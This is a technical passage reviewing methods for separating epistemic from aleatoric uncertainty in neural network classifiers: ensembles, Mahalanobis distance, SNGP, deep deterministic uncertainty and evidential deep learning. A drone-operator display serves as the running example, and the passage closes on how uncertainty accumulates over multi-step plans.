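The variance of a single category's probability can understate disagreement when the category is unlikely. Suppose three models give "armoured vehicle" 0% and the fourth gives it 20%. The mean is 5% and the variance is 0.0075, which looks negligible on a scale that runs up to 0.25. But with a mean of 5%, the variance can never exceed 0.0475, however much the models disagree. This matters because an operator may well want to hear about a possible armoured vehicle even when the most likely answer is "truck".

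Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by dividing by the mean. Their epistemic uncertainty for category k is

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2 × mean of p_k)

In the example this gives 0.075. The same variance around a mean of 50% would give 0.0075. Dividing by the mean follows from the entropy function, which curves most steeply near zero, so a given shift in probability counts for more there. The sum of the C_k over all categories approximates the mutual information, and each C_k can be read as its category's share. The approximation is weakest for rare categories with lopsided predictions, and Toure and Stephens give a warning figure for such cases.

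They tested the measure on about 40,000 photographs of retinas, sorted into four grades of diabetic damage, the upper two of which require treatment. A Bayesian network made 30 predictions for each test image, and the 20% most uncertain images were passed to a doctor. When these were selected by mutual information, the network misclassified 33.9% of the remaining serious cases as safe. Selecting by the larger of the C_k for the two serious grades reduced this to 30.2%, while using the plain variances for those grades gave 40.9%. Averaged over all referral rates, the gap between C_k and mutual information was larger, with 0.285 for C_k and 0.436 for mutual information.

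These gains are useful, but a network that labels 30% of serious cases safe is hardly fit for a clinic. The gains also depend on how the predictions were made. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same measure was barely better than mutual information (0.419 against 0.425). A different score, which measures how probability moves back and forth between a safe and a serious grade from one run to the next, did best at 0.197.

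For a display, the patterns behind the errors may be more interesting than the averages. Among patients with the most serious grade of damage, the network wrongly called some healthy and placed others one grade too low. The average mutual information was almost the same for both errors, at 0.024 and 0.027. But when the network wrongly answered "healthy", its epistemic uncertainty was concentrated on the second most serious grade. A doctor who saw "healthy" next to a mark of disagreement about a grade that needs treatment would have reason to look again.

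A drone's screen could do the same, for example by showing "truck, 93%" and adding that the models disagree about "armoured vehicle". If they disagreed only about "tractor", the operator could probably ignore the disagreement.

### Models that are wrong together

All these formulas assume that models disagree where epistemic uncertainty is high. This is reasonable because the training data push every network towards the same answers on familiar images and constrain their answers less on unfamiliar ones. But the networks in an ensemble usually share a design, a training set and a training procedure, so they may make the same mistakes.

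If slats appear only on trucks in the training photographs, all four networks may learn to associate trucks with the slats of a cargo bed, as the earlier classifier did. Each then gives 99% for "truck" to a vehicle with boldly striped camouflage. The epistemic uncertainty is zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.056. The operator sees a confident answer and, worse, an apparent assurance that the models know this kind of vehicle.

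Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". They divide a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of all the networks that training could have produced. Variance is the scatter of those networks around their average, and disagreement among models can reveal only this part of the error.

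They illustrate the point with an ensemble fitted to an artificial curve. One stretch of the curve has almost no noise but a complicated shape, which the networks all smooth over in the same way. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty there is low, and its aleatoric uncertainty is much too high, because the learned noise estimate absorbs the shared error. On a drone's display, this model error would look like a problem with the picture. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that the spread of predictions cannot reflect this bias, but argues that models meeting a condition it calls epistemic calibration can still be trusted locally.

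Jiménez and colleagues add that networks trained on the same images differ only because of randomness in training. Their disagreement therefore does not measure how much the answer would have changed with a different set of images. Resampling the data for each network would capture some of this variation, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that it reduced accuracy.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves more generally that an ensemble's disagreement depends on the training procedure and need not track the ignorance it is supposed to measure. In one case, networks are trained across many data sets to output the best single prediction that the data allow, and training leads all of them to that prediction. For a camouflage pattern about which the data contain no information, they all output 50%, so their disagreement is zero and frame B becomes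 indistinguishable from frame A. In the other case, which is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale would quadruple the reported epistemic variance without changing what the networks can learn from the data.

In *Wrong Together* (2026), several different models simulated the answers that people in various countries would give to survey questions, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Disagreement among the models still identified invalid comparisons better than the entropy of the averaged answer did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.65. But 63.7% of the comparisons were invalid, and setting aside the fifth with the most disagreement only reduced that share to 54.8%.

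Sharing early layers among the members of an ensemble saves computing, which would be useful on a drone. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble of this kind that predicts a robot's movements. Fully separate networks were about half as overconfident as the shared version, but still overconfident by a factor of 5.2 when predicting 100 steps ahead. Ranges meant to contain the true value 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time.

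The ranking can fail as well. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five networks had a correlation of 0.678 with their actual error in situations similar to the training data. When the robot acted at random and reached less familiar situations, the correlation was 0.027, so disagreement was almost no guide to error where an operator most needs a warning. This is only one family of models, and the ensembles of Christensen and colleagues did detect unfamiliar images. Still, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, measuring disagreement doesn't explicitly compare a new input with the training data, so engineers have to test whether disagreement responds to unfamiliar inputs.

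## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input if all its networks make the same mistake. Comparing each new image with a single network's training images is a more direct way to look for unfamiliar inputs. The distance between them serves as the epistemic estimate, and the entropy of the network's softmax probabilities serves as the aleatoric estimate.

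These methods compare features, usually the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. Comparing raw pixels would be of little use, since a truck seen from a slightly different angle differs in almost every pixel.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a distance score that works with any trained softmax classifier. They run the training images through the network and record the average features μ_c of each category c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread around these averages and which of them vary together. For a new image with features f, the squared distance to category c is

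d² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The score uses the distance to the nearest category. If the features vary independently, d² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. The striped vehicle received 99.3% for "truck" because it activated the "slats" feature five times as strongly as an ordinary truck. If trucks have an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on that feature, the vehicle lies eight standard deviations from the truck average, so the same activation that raised its softmax score also marks it as unfamiliar.

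Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the score caught 55% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for softmax confidence. This rose to 96% when they also changed each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest category before measuring, and combined distances from several layers. They report that these additions can be tuned without any unfamiliar images, which matters when none are available, as with a camouflage pattern the enemy has not yet used.

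The method needs little memory. The covariance matrix for the 768 features of ViT-B/16 would take about 2.4 megabytes. Once engineers have labelled pictures of a new vehicle, they can also add it as a category by computing its average features and updating the covariance, without retraining the network.

### Feature collapse

These measures work only if the network gives unfamiliar objects different features from familiar ones. Training rewards features that distinguish trucks from armoured vehicles, and the network can discard everything else. A novel object can then have the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse.

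van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two clusters of points on a plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They also proved that training encourages collapse in deep kernel learning, a family of models that make predictions from the similarity between features. The training objective of these models contains a penalty that shrinks as the features move closer together.

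One such model classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but separated them from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than guessing. With a network designed to resist collapse, the AUROC was 0.959. A second model's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The resistant network also had a different architecture, so its resistance may not explain the whole gain.

### Spectral normalisation

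A network resists collapse if distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. The formal condition is

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

where h(x) stands for the features of input x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound stops different inputs from merging. The upper bound stops a trivial change, such as sensor noise, from moving the features a long way.

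Residual networks can meet this condition because each block outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). If two inputs differ by 1 and their corrections differ by at most 0.5, the block's outputs differ by between 0.5 and 1.5, so the correction cannot erase the difference. Spectral normalisation limits how much the corrections can differ by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. At each training step, it estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit.

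The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten blocks with a limit of 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, so a difference between inputs could still shrink about a thousandfold. The proof also requires as many features as input values, but image classifiers compress their inputs heavily. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) accept in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that strictly preserving distance is impossible and probably undesirable, since a network with very tight limits can hardly learn anything. They treat the limit as a setting to tune.

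It is also unclear which distances the network should preserve. A shadow across a familiar truck may change more pixels than a new coat of paint. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) acknowledges that distance between raw inputs may mean little, but argues that the network still has some flexibility to learn more meaningful features and that training encourages this.

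### A Gaussian process on the features

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu et al., 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process as the last layer. The Gaussian process bases its prediction on similarity to the training examples, whereas an ordinary last layer can become more confident as features move away from them, as it did with the striped vehicle. In SNGP, two images whose features lie a distance r apart have a similarity of exp(−r²/2), which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

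When an image is far from all the training images, its similarity to each of them is close to zero. The logits then shrink towards zero, and their variance v rises to its maximum. SNGP divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax, which flattens the probabilities further. With two possible answers, the probability for the striped vehicle would drop from 99.3% towards 50%.

Liu and colleagues prove that an even split is the best answer when the model has no information about the unfamiliar input and the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case. They add that an even split is too cautious when a new object resembles a known category, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. The same may be true of a known hull in new paint.

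Their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 include a version without spectral normalisation. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Network | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, damaged images | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
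| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

SNGP performed nearly as well as an ensemble of ten networks while using about as much computation as one. The gain came from the Gaussian process, and spectral normalisation contributed almost nothing in this comparison. Spectral normalisation helped more when a chatbot had to recognise requests outside its services, raising the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969.

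*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that it doesn't capture differences between the solutions that training could have reached. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found another weakness in a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data. After training on 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty was appropriately high inside the gap, but after training on a million, it was as low there as where SNGP had data. They attribute this to the approximation that makes SNGP fast. Their own model uses a different approximation and runs only 3% slower than an ordinary network.

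The bigger problem for the drone's operator is that SNGP still produces one set of probabilities. It would correctly give frame B a probability of about 50%, but 50% is also the right answer for frame A, so the two frames would again look the same on the screen.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fit a Gaussian to the features of each category. The sum of these Gaussians, weighted by how common each category is, gives a density that is high where training images are plentiful and low elsewhere. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty, and softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

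The agent has to check the density before the entropy. If the density is low, neither the label nor the entropy can be trusted. Mukhoti and colleagues show that networks trained on the same data may give the same unfamiliar image low, high or middling softmax entropy. If the density is high, the entropy indicates whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

Distance alone can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. DUQ, an earlier method, reports only the distance to the nearest category's centre. An ambiguous image such as frame A may fall between two centres and be far from both, as an unfamiliar image would be.

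To test the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous handwritten digits to a standard set of clear ones and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy distinguished clear digits from ambiguous ones but took arbitrary values on clothing. Density distinguished digits from clothing and, as intended, did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. The densities of digits and clothing were separate in a residual network with spectral normalisation but overlapped in two older designs without these features.

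A second test used the network to select which images people should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A network learns little from labelled ambiguous digits. The network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images when they were selected by density, but never got much above 50% when they were selected by softmax entropy. This is good evidence that the density reading was not simply responding to ambiguity.

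Results on photographs depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.972 for disagreement among five networks. On ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of photographs from outside the ImageNet categories, density scored only 0.594 and 0.632 with two residual networks. Softmax entropy was at chance, and disagreement among three networks scored 0.555 and 0.580, so an operator could not rely on any of the three methods for such images.

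The two readings also have different units. In the library that *probly* (2026) describes, one is an entropy and the other a negative log-likelihood, and the default version of the method provides no total. A display would have to show them separately or use the density to trigger a warning when it crosses a threshold set on familiar images.

### Frame B with and without its paint

Suppose the network has two independent features, one for the shape of the hull and one for paint. In frame B, the hull is one standard deviation from the average armoured vehicle and the paint is six. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1² + 6² = 37. If the features follow bell curves, about 95% of familiar armoured vehicles have a squared distance below 6, so the display would correctly report an unfamiliar input.

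But if paint never helped to tell the training vehicles apart, the network may have learned to ignore it. If the paint feature moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, the squared distance is 1.04 and the vehicle is classed as familiar. The score then depends on the other features.

| What happens to the new paint | Score | Distance | What the display suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It survives as a distinct feature | 50% | Large | The classifier doesn't know this vehicle |
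| The network ignores it and uses the hull | 95% armoured vehicle | Small | A familiar armoured vehicle |
| It breaks up the outline, and the features match those of distant smudges | 50% | Small | An unclear picture, as in frame A |
| It registers as the slats of a normal cargo bed | 99% truck | Small | A familiar truck |

In the second row, collapse does no harm and probably produces the right answer. In the third row, it leads the operator to move closer for a better picture, which won't help if the paint still hides the hull. The fourth row is the most dangerous because the distance reading makes a wrong answer look reliable.

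Spectral normalisation makes the case in the first row more likely, but it also makes the network more likely to flag repainted vehicles that it would have identified correctly. This may partly explain why, in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, a distance-based score was much worse than the plain score at catching errors on new varieties of known categories. A large distance is evidence that the vehicle looks new, but a vehicle can look new and still be labelled correctly.

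### Training a separate output for each kind

Distance and density methods calculate epistemic uncertainty from features that the network learned for another purpose. Two 2026 papers on text, by overlapping teams, instead train outputs dedicated to estimating it.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CREDENCE. To classify a restaurant review, it first answers intermediate questions, such as whether the reviewer liked the service. Five small output layers answer each question, and the variance of their answers is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained to predict disagreement among human annotators, gives the aleatoric estimate.

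On a set of restaurant reviews called CEBaB, CREDENCE's aleatoric output had a correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators answered "unknown", against 0.356 for the best rival. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of only about 0.3 with its errors. CREDENCE sorted the reviews into four groups by whether each estimate was high or low. It classified 78.8% correctly when both were low, 56.6% when only the epistemic one was high, and 85.7% when only the aleatoric one was high. Accuracy may have been higher in that last group than when both were low because the ambiguity concerned the intermediate questions. For example, the one-word review "Disappointing." gives no information about the food or the service, but it is plainly negative. A drone operator would need an estimate of ambiguity about the final answer.

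*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) trains the epistemic output too, using the size of the model's errors as its target. The target for the aleatoric output is the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", the target is 0.67 nats. The two outputs share no trainable weights.

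Across five text datasets, the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for ensembles, dropout and other standard methods. The epistemic estimate's correlation with errors was 0.33 to 0.38, slightly above the 0.26 to 0.31 of ensembles. The aleatoric estimate improved more. Its correlation with measured ambiguity was 0.42 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 to 0.41 for ensembles.

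The near-zero correlation between the estimates is less impressive because training penalized it. Without the penalty, the correlation on CEBaB was still only 0.175, but the epistemic estimate's correlation with errors was just 0.018, so the low correlation between the estimates may only mean that the epistemic one was mostly noise. Accuracy was also far lower without the penalty, at 58.6% against 82.3%, so the runs probably differed in more than the penalty.

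Using errors as the epistemic target also causes a problem for frame A. For each smudge, the classifier gives truck and armoured vehicle 50% each, so its error is 0.5 whichever the vehicle turns out to be. An output trained on these errors would show high epistemic uncertainty when the uncertainty is purely aleatoric. Mukherjee and colleagues' argument for separation assumes that errors and annotator disagreement are roughly unrelated in the data, but with blurred vehicles they would be closely related. For frame B, the epistemic output is itself a small network, and no training example determines what its value should be for new camouflage. Neither paper's main results measure how well the estimates flag unfamiliar inputs.

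The aleatoric output also needs several labels for each example. CEBaB has five, but military images may have only one, and the entropy of a single label is always zero. Even five labels give only a rough measure. If annotators are equally likely to call a smudge a truck or an armoured vehicle, all five will agree one time in 16, and the smudge will count as perfectly clear. CREDENCE can instead learn a noise estimate from its errors, much as Kendall and Gal did, but the aleatoric output's correlation with annotator disagreement then falls from 0.785 to 0.523.

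*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) used a set of face images on which several annotators had voted for the emotion shown. Its system defers ambiguous faces and rejects unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary test images, the aleatoric score correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.657, but the epistemic score correlated with it nearly as strongly, at 0.586. When a familiar face had a high epistemic score, therefore, annotators had often disagreed about its emotion.

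## Networks that report how much evidence they have

An evidential network estimates its epistemic uncertainty in a single run, without an ensemble or a separate density model. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. The US Army Research Laboratory, where Kaplan worked, and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

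They keep the layers of an ordinary classifier but replace softmax with a function that outputs only non-negative numbers, such as a ReLU. Each output e_k is treated as an amount of evidence for answer k. With K possible answers,

S = total evidence + K

belief in answer k = e_k / S

u = K / S

The beliefs and u add up to 1, so u is the share that the evidence does not assign to any answer. To get ordinary probabilities, one splits u equally among the answers and adds each share to that answer's belief, which gives (e_k + 1)/S for answer k.

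| | Evidence (armoured, truck) | Beliefs | u | Probability of "armoured vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A, the distant smudge | 40, 40 | 0.488, 0.488 | 0.024 | 50% |
| Frame B, the new camouflage | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 50% |
| A clear picture of a familiar truck | 0, 80 | 0, 0.976 | 0.024 | 1% |

An ideal network would give these values. The confidence score is 50% in both frames, but u differs. The value of u is the same for the smudge and the clear truck because the classifier's training data includes plenty of examples of both.

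The formulas come from subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain probabilities, which treats each unit of evidence as one observation. Evidence of 40 and 40 is like having checked 80 such smudges and found 40 armoured vehicles. The share of armoured vehicles among all such smudges is then probably close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. With no evidence, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of the probabilities themselves, describes both situations, and the evidence sets its shape.

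The value of u also depends on the number of possible answers. Evidence of 40 for one answer and none for the rest gives a u of 0.05 with two answers, 0.2 with ten and 0.96 with a thousand. An operator therefore can't compare u between classifiers with different numbers of answers.

### Three routes to a hospital

Kaplan (2018) showed what such a display might look like in an Army briefing, *Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making*. In his invented example, a commander has to send medical supplies across a city divided between two factions, the Capulets and the Montagues. Route A crosses Capulet territory, Route C crosses Montague territory, and Route B follows the border, passing a market with a surveillance camera. The slides give three numbers for each route: belief in "safe", belief in "danger", and u.

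The paper behind the slides, by Kaplan and colleagues, explains where the numbers come from. An evidential network classifies the camera's pictures as normal or violent activity. A separate Bayesian network combines the evidential network's output with attendance at each faction's civic centres, which tends to be high when that faction is hostile. The Bayesian network learned these connections from 100 days of reports.

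| Today's reports | Route B (safe, danger, u) | Route A | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77, 0.21, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.77, 0.02 |
| Capulet attendance normal, Montague high, market normal | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.84, 0.03 |
| Both attendances normal, market normal | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.54, 0.37, 0.09 |
| Both attendances normal, market violent | 0.02, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.66, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.54, 0.37, 0.09 |
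| Both attendances normal, camera network has no evidence | 0.79, 0.08, 0.13 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.55, 0.36, 0.09 |

In the fourth row, Route B has 0.02 for "safe", 0.50 for "danger" and 0.48 uncommitted. As a single probability, that is a 74% chance of danger. Route C with no reports has a 78% chance, so a display with one number per route would make them look similar. But Route C's figure is based on all 100 days, and Route B's on the equivalent of about two. Violence in the market is very rare when both factions attend their civic centres normally, so the Bayesian network has almost no data on the roads for days with that combination.

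Even with no reports at all, u is only 0.02, because the model falls back on its general record of 100 days, which is a solid basis for an average. The commander's uncertainty about today appears instead in the split between "safe" and "danger". For Route B, the reports in the second row raise belief in "safe" from 0.77 to 0.91 while u stays at 0.02. This fits the definition of aleatoric uncertainty as relative to a given set of inputs, but a commander could easily misread a u of 0.02 to mean that the picture of today's situation is complete.

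In the last row, the camera is working but its network can't interpret the scene, so the camera's own u is 1. That uncertainty shrinks to 0.13 in the figures for Route B, next to a reassuring 0.79 for "safe". In the story, the system identifies the camera to the commander as the source of the uncertainty, and his staff watch the footage. They see a crowd performing a synchronised dance, which turns out to be a ritual before an attack on outsiders, and the commander sends a heavy escort. The route figures alone would probably not have prompted anyone to look. A display of this kind has to show u for each source as well as for the final answer.

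### Training a network to produce evidence

For the Bayesian network, evidence is close to a literal count of days. A neural network has no such count for a new image, so it has to learn how much evidence to output. Its training labels give the right answer for each image, but not the right amount of evidence.

For a training image, Sensoy and colleagues add up the following over all the answers:

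(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)

Here y_k is 1 if answer k is correct and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability the network gives to answer k. The first part penalizes errors. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. Together they reward the network for producing more evidence whenever that doesn't worsen the fit.

A further penalty works in the opposite direction. It removes the evidence for the correct label and measures how far the remainder is from no evidence at all, a state Sensoy and colleagues call "I do not know". The weight of this penalty, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because full strength from the start could push difficult images to zero evidence before the network had learned to classify them. Training requires no unfamiliar images, but the hope is that a network trained not to produce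 misleading evidence will also produce little evidence for them.

This often worked in tests. An ordinary network trained on handwritten digits confidently classified a "1" rotated by 60 to 100 degrees as a "2", while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. When shown letters after training on digits, the evidential network spread its probabilities more evenly across the digits than an ensemble, dropout and several Bayesian networks did. It was almost as accurate on digits as the ordinary network (99.3% against 99.4%).

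These comparisons measured the entropy of the final probabilities, because the rival methods don't produce u. Entropy is at its maximum for both of the drone's frames, so the results show that the network's predictions for letters were suitably uncertain, but not that u can distinguish an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one. Evidential networks have since ranked low in benchmarks.

### Why u depends on the designer's settings

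For the smudge in frame A, u depends heavily on λ, even when the training data stay the same. The training smudges have evenly mixed labels, so evidence for either answer is misleading half the time. With λ at 1, the loss of Sensoy and colleagues is lowest when the evidence is about 0.12 for each answer. That gives a u of 0.89, and the display would present a very familiar kind of image as almost unknown. With λ at 0.01, the best evidence is 24 for each answer and u is 0.04.

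Both settings are in use. The software library *probly* sets the final weight to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 for ImageNet.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) were the first to formalise this objection, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Their simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. The data record heads and tails, but not how uncertain a learner should be after a given number of tosses. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the learner is completely certain of its estimate, whether it has seen ten tosses or 100,000. With a penalty, the reported uncertainty depends largely on the penalty's weight. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, it was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 4.9 with 0.1 and 8.2 with 10, on a scale where 9.97 means complete ignorance.

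For the larger weights in this simulation, the figure fell as tosses accumulated. But Bengs and colleagues point out that a real network's loss includes the penalty once for every training image, so the penalty's influence does not fade as the data grow.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in two of the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, and one of the theorems does not survive the correction. They then proved something stronger. In several widely used variants, the penalty applies to all the evidence, including evidence for the correct label. The ideal result of training is then a total of 1/λ units of evidence for every familiar image, divided in proportion to the true probabilities. This means that

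u = K / (K + 1/λ)

With λ at 1/80, the drone's classifier would learn the values given above for the smudge and the familiar truck, with a u of 0.024 for each. If it fitted the data perfectly, it would learn the same values from a thousand training images as from a million, because the "80 observations" come from the designer's choice of λ.

Experiments on photographs were consistent with this. As Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the data, changed with λ.

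Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks' uncertainty with a direct measurement in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They trained an ordinary network 100 times on an artificial problem with two possible answers, using a fresh sample of data each time, and recorded how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no data, and changing λ did not bring the two much closer. The researchers describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole.

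Still, u can help find unfamiliar images, because training raises the total evidence for familiar images and the total is often lower elsewhere. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as λ shrank, so an engineer who tunes λ for detection also changes the u that operators see on familiar images.

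These networks are not even guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose evidence for "truck" is proportional to the "slats" feature, and an ordinary truck produces 40 units. The boldly striped vehicle, a type absent from the training data, would produce 200. Its u would be 0.01, against 0.05 for the real truck, so the display would show more evidence for "truck" with the striped vehicle than with the real truck.

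### Replies and repairs

Some defenders accept the criticism and claim less for the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to users' clicks, treats it as a heuristic that can give a useful proxy for uncertainty if engineers add a suitable penalty and stop training early. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high u away from the training data as intentional. That is a fair answer if u only has to trigger a warning, but it doesn't help an operator who has to decide what 0.48 means.

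Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical defence in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They show that evidence can be read as a set of imaginary observations in a generalised form of Bayesian inference, with λ controlling how strongly each observation counts. They also replace the equal division of u with a base rate, the probability of each answer before any evidence:

probability = belief + u × base rate

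If nine out of ten vehicles in an area are trucks, a classifier with no evidence would give 90% for "truck" with a u of 1. This is a sensible starting point for a drone, but it means a high probability can appear without any evidence from the image, so the screen would have to show u beside it. The Bayesian reading explains what the settings do but doesn't remove them, and according to the paper, u does not fall to zero however much data the network receives.

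Other work changes where the evidence comes from. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), who derive the same formula for u as Shen and colleagues, propose a repair in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They train a classifier and a density model separately and set

evidence for answer k = number of training images × density at this image × probability of k

This makes evidence roughly a count of similar training images again. With 80 such images near the smudge, u is 0.024, and with 800 it falls to 0.002. For the new camouflage, the density should be close to zero and u close to 1. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the uncertainty vanishes on familiar inputs as data accumulate, provided that both models become accurate, which is hard to achieve for images. Shen and colleagues found that two earlier density-based evidential methods had no clear advantage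 on photographs, and feature collapse could still prevent the density model from detecting the new paint.

Shen and colleagues' fix is to train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic estimate does fall as the training set grows, and it was among the best of the methods they compared, both at detecting unfamiliar images and at catching errors. Only training takes extra computing, so a drone would still run just one network. But the evidential network can only learn the other networks' disagreement, so if they all mistake stripes for slats, it will too.

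*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new loss and adds a layer that scores features by their direction, which keeps evidence from growing too large. This should limit the damage from the magnified stripes. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) rejects the original justification as unprincipled and builds a training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for describing missing knowledge.

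*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports that the epistemic estimate of its variant, MoDEX, falls as the training set grows. But it acknowledges that MoDEX shares the general limits of evidential methods, and it recommends the estimate for relative comparisons. Jürgens and colleagues likewise think that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative comparisons. Instead of u, a drone's display could therefore show how an image ranks against familiar ones, such as "less evidence than 98% of known vehicles". Changing λ could turn a u of 0.48 into almost any other number, but the rank would stay the same as long as the images stayed in the same order.

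## Agents that plan ahead or run on language models

The methods described so far estimate uncertainty for one input at a time. An operator who sends a drone to photograph a river crossing also wants to know how likely the drone is to get there before its battery runs out. That depends on hundreds of small movements, and the prediction of each movement starts from the predicted result of the previous one.

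### How uncertainty grows over a plan

Suppose the drone's software predicts its position along the route second by second. Gusts push the drone forwards or backwards at random by about 1 metre each second. They partly cancel out, so the resulting standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. The software has also estimated, from a few test flights, how fast the drone flies at a given throttle setting, and is off by about 0.2 metres per second. This error is the same every second, so it never cancels out.

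| Seconds ahead | Uncertainty from gusts (aleatoric) | Uncertainty from the learned speed (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 metre | 0.2 metres |
| 25 | 5 metres | 5 metres |
| 100 | 10 metres | 20 metres |

Engineers who tested only one-second predictions would consider the epistemic part negligible, yet it dominates the forecast for 100 seconds.

Epistemic uncertainty can also link the steps of a plan, as it linked the ten vehicles in new camouflage. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the software gives each a 95% chance of success. If the steps fail independently, the plan succeeds only 36% of the time. If the other 5% is doubt about whether the software has learned the drone's handling correctly, the steps succeed or fail together, and the plan has a 95% chance of success.

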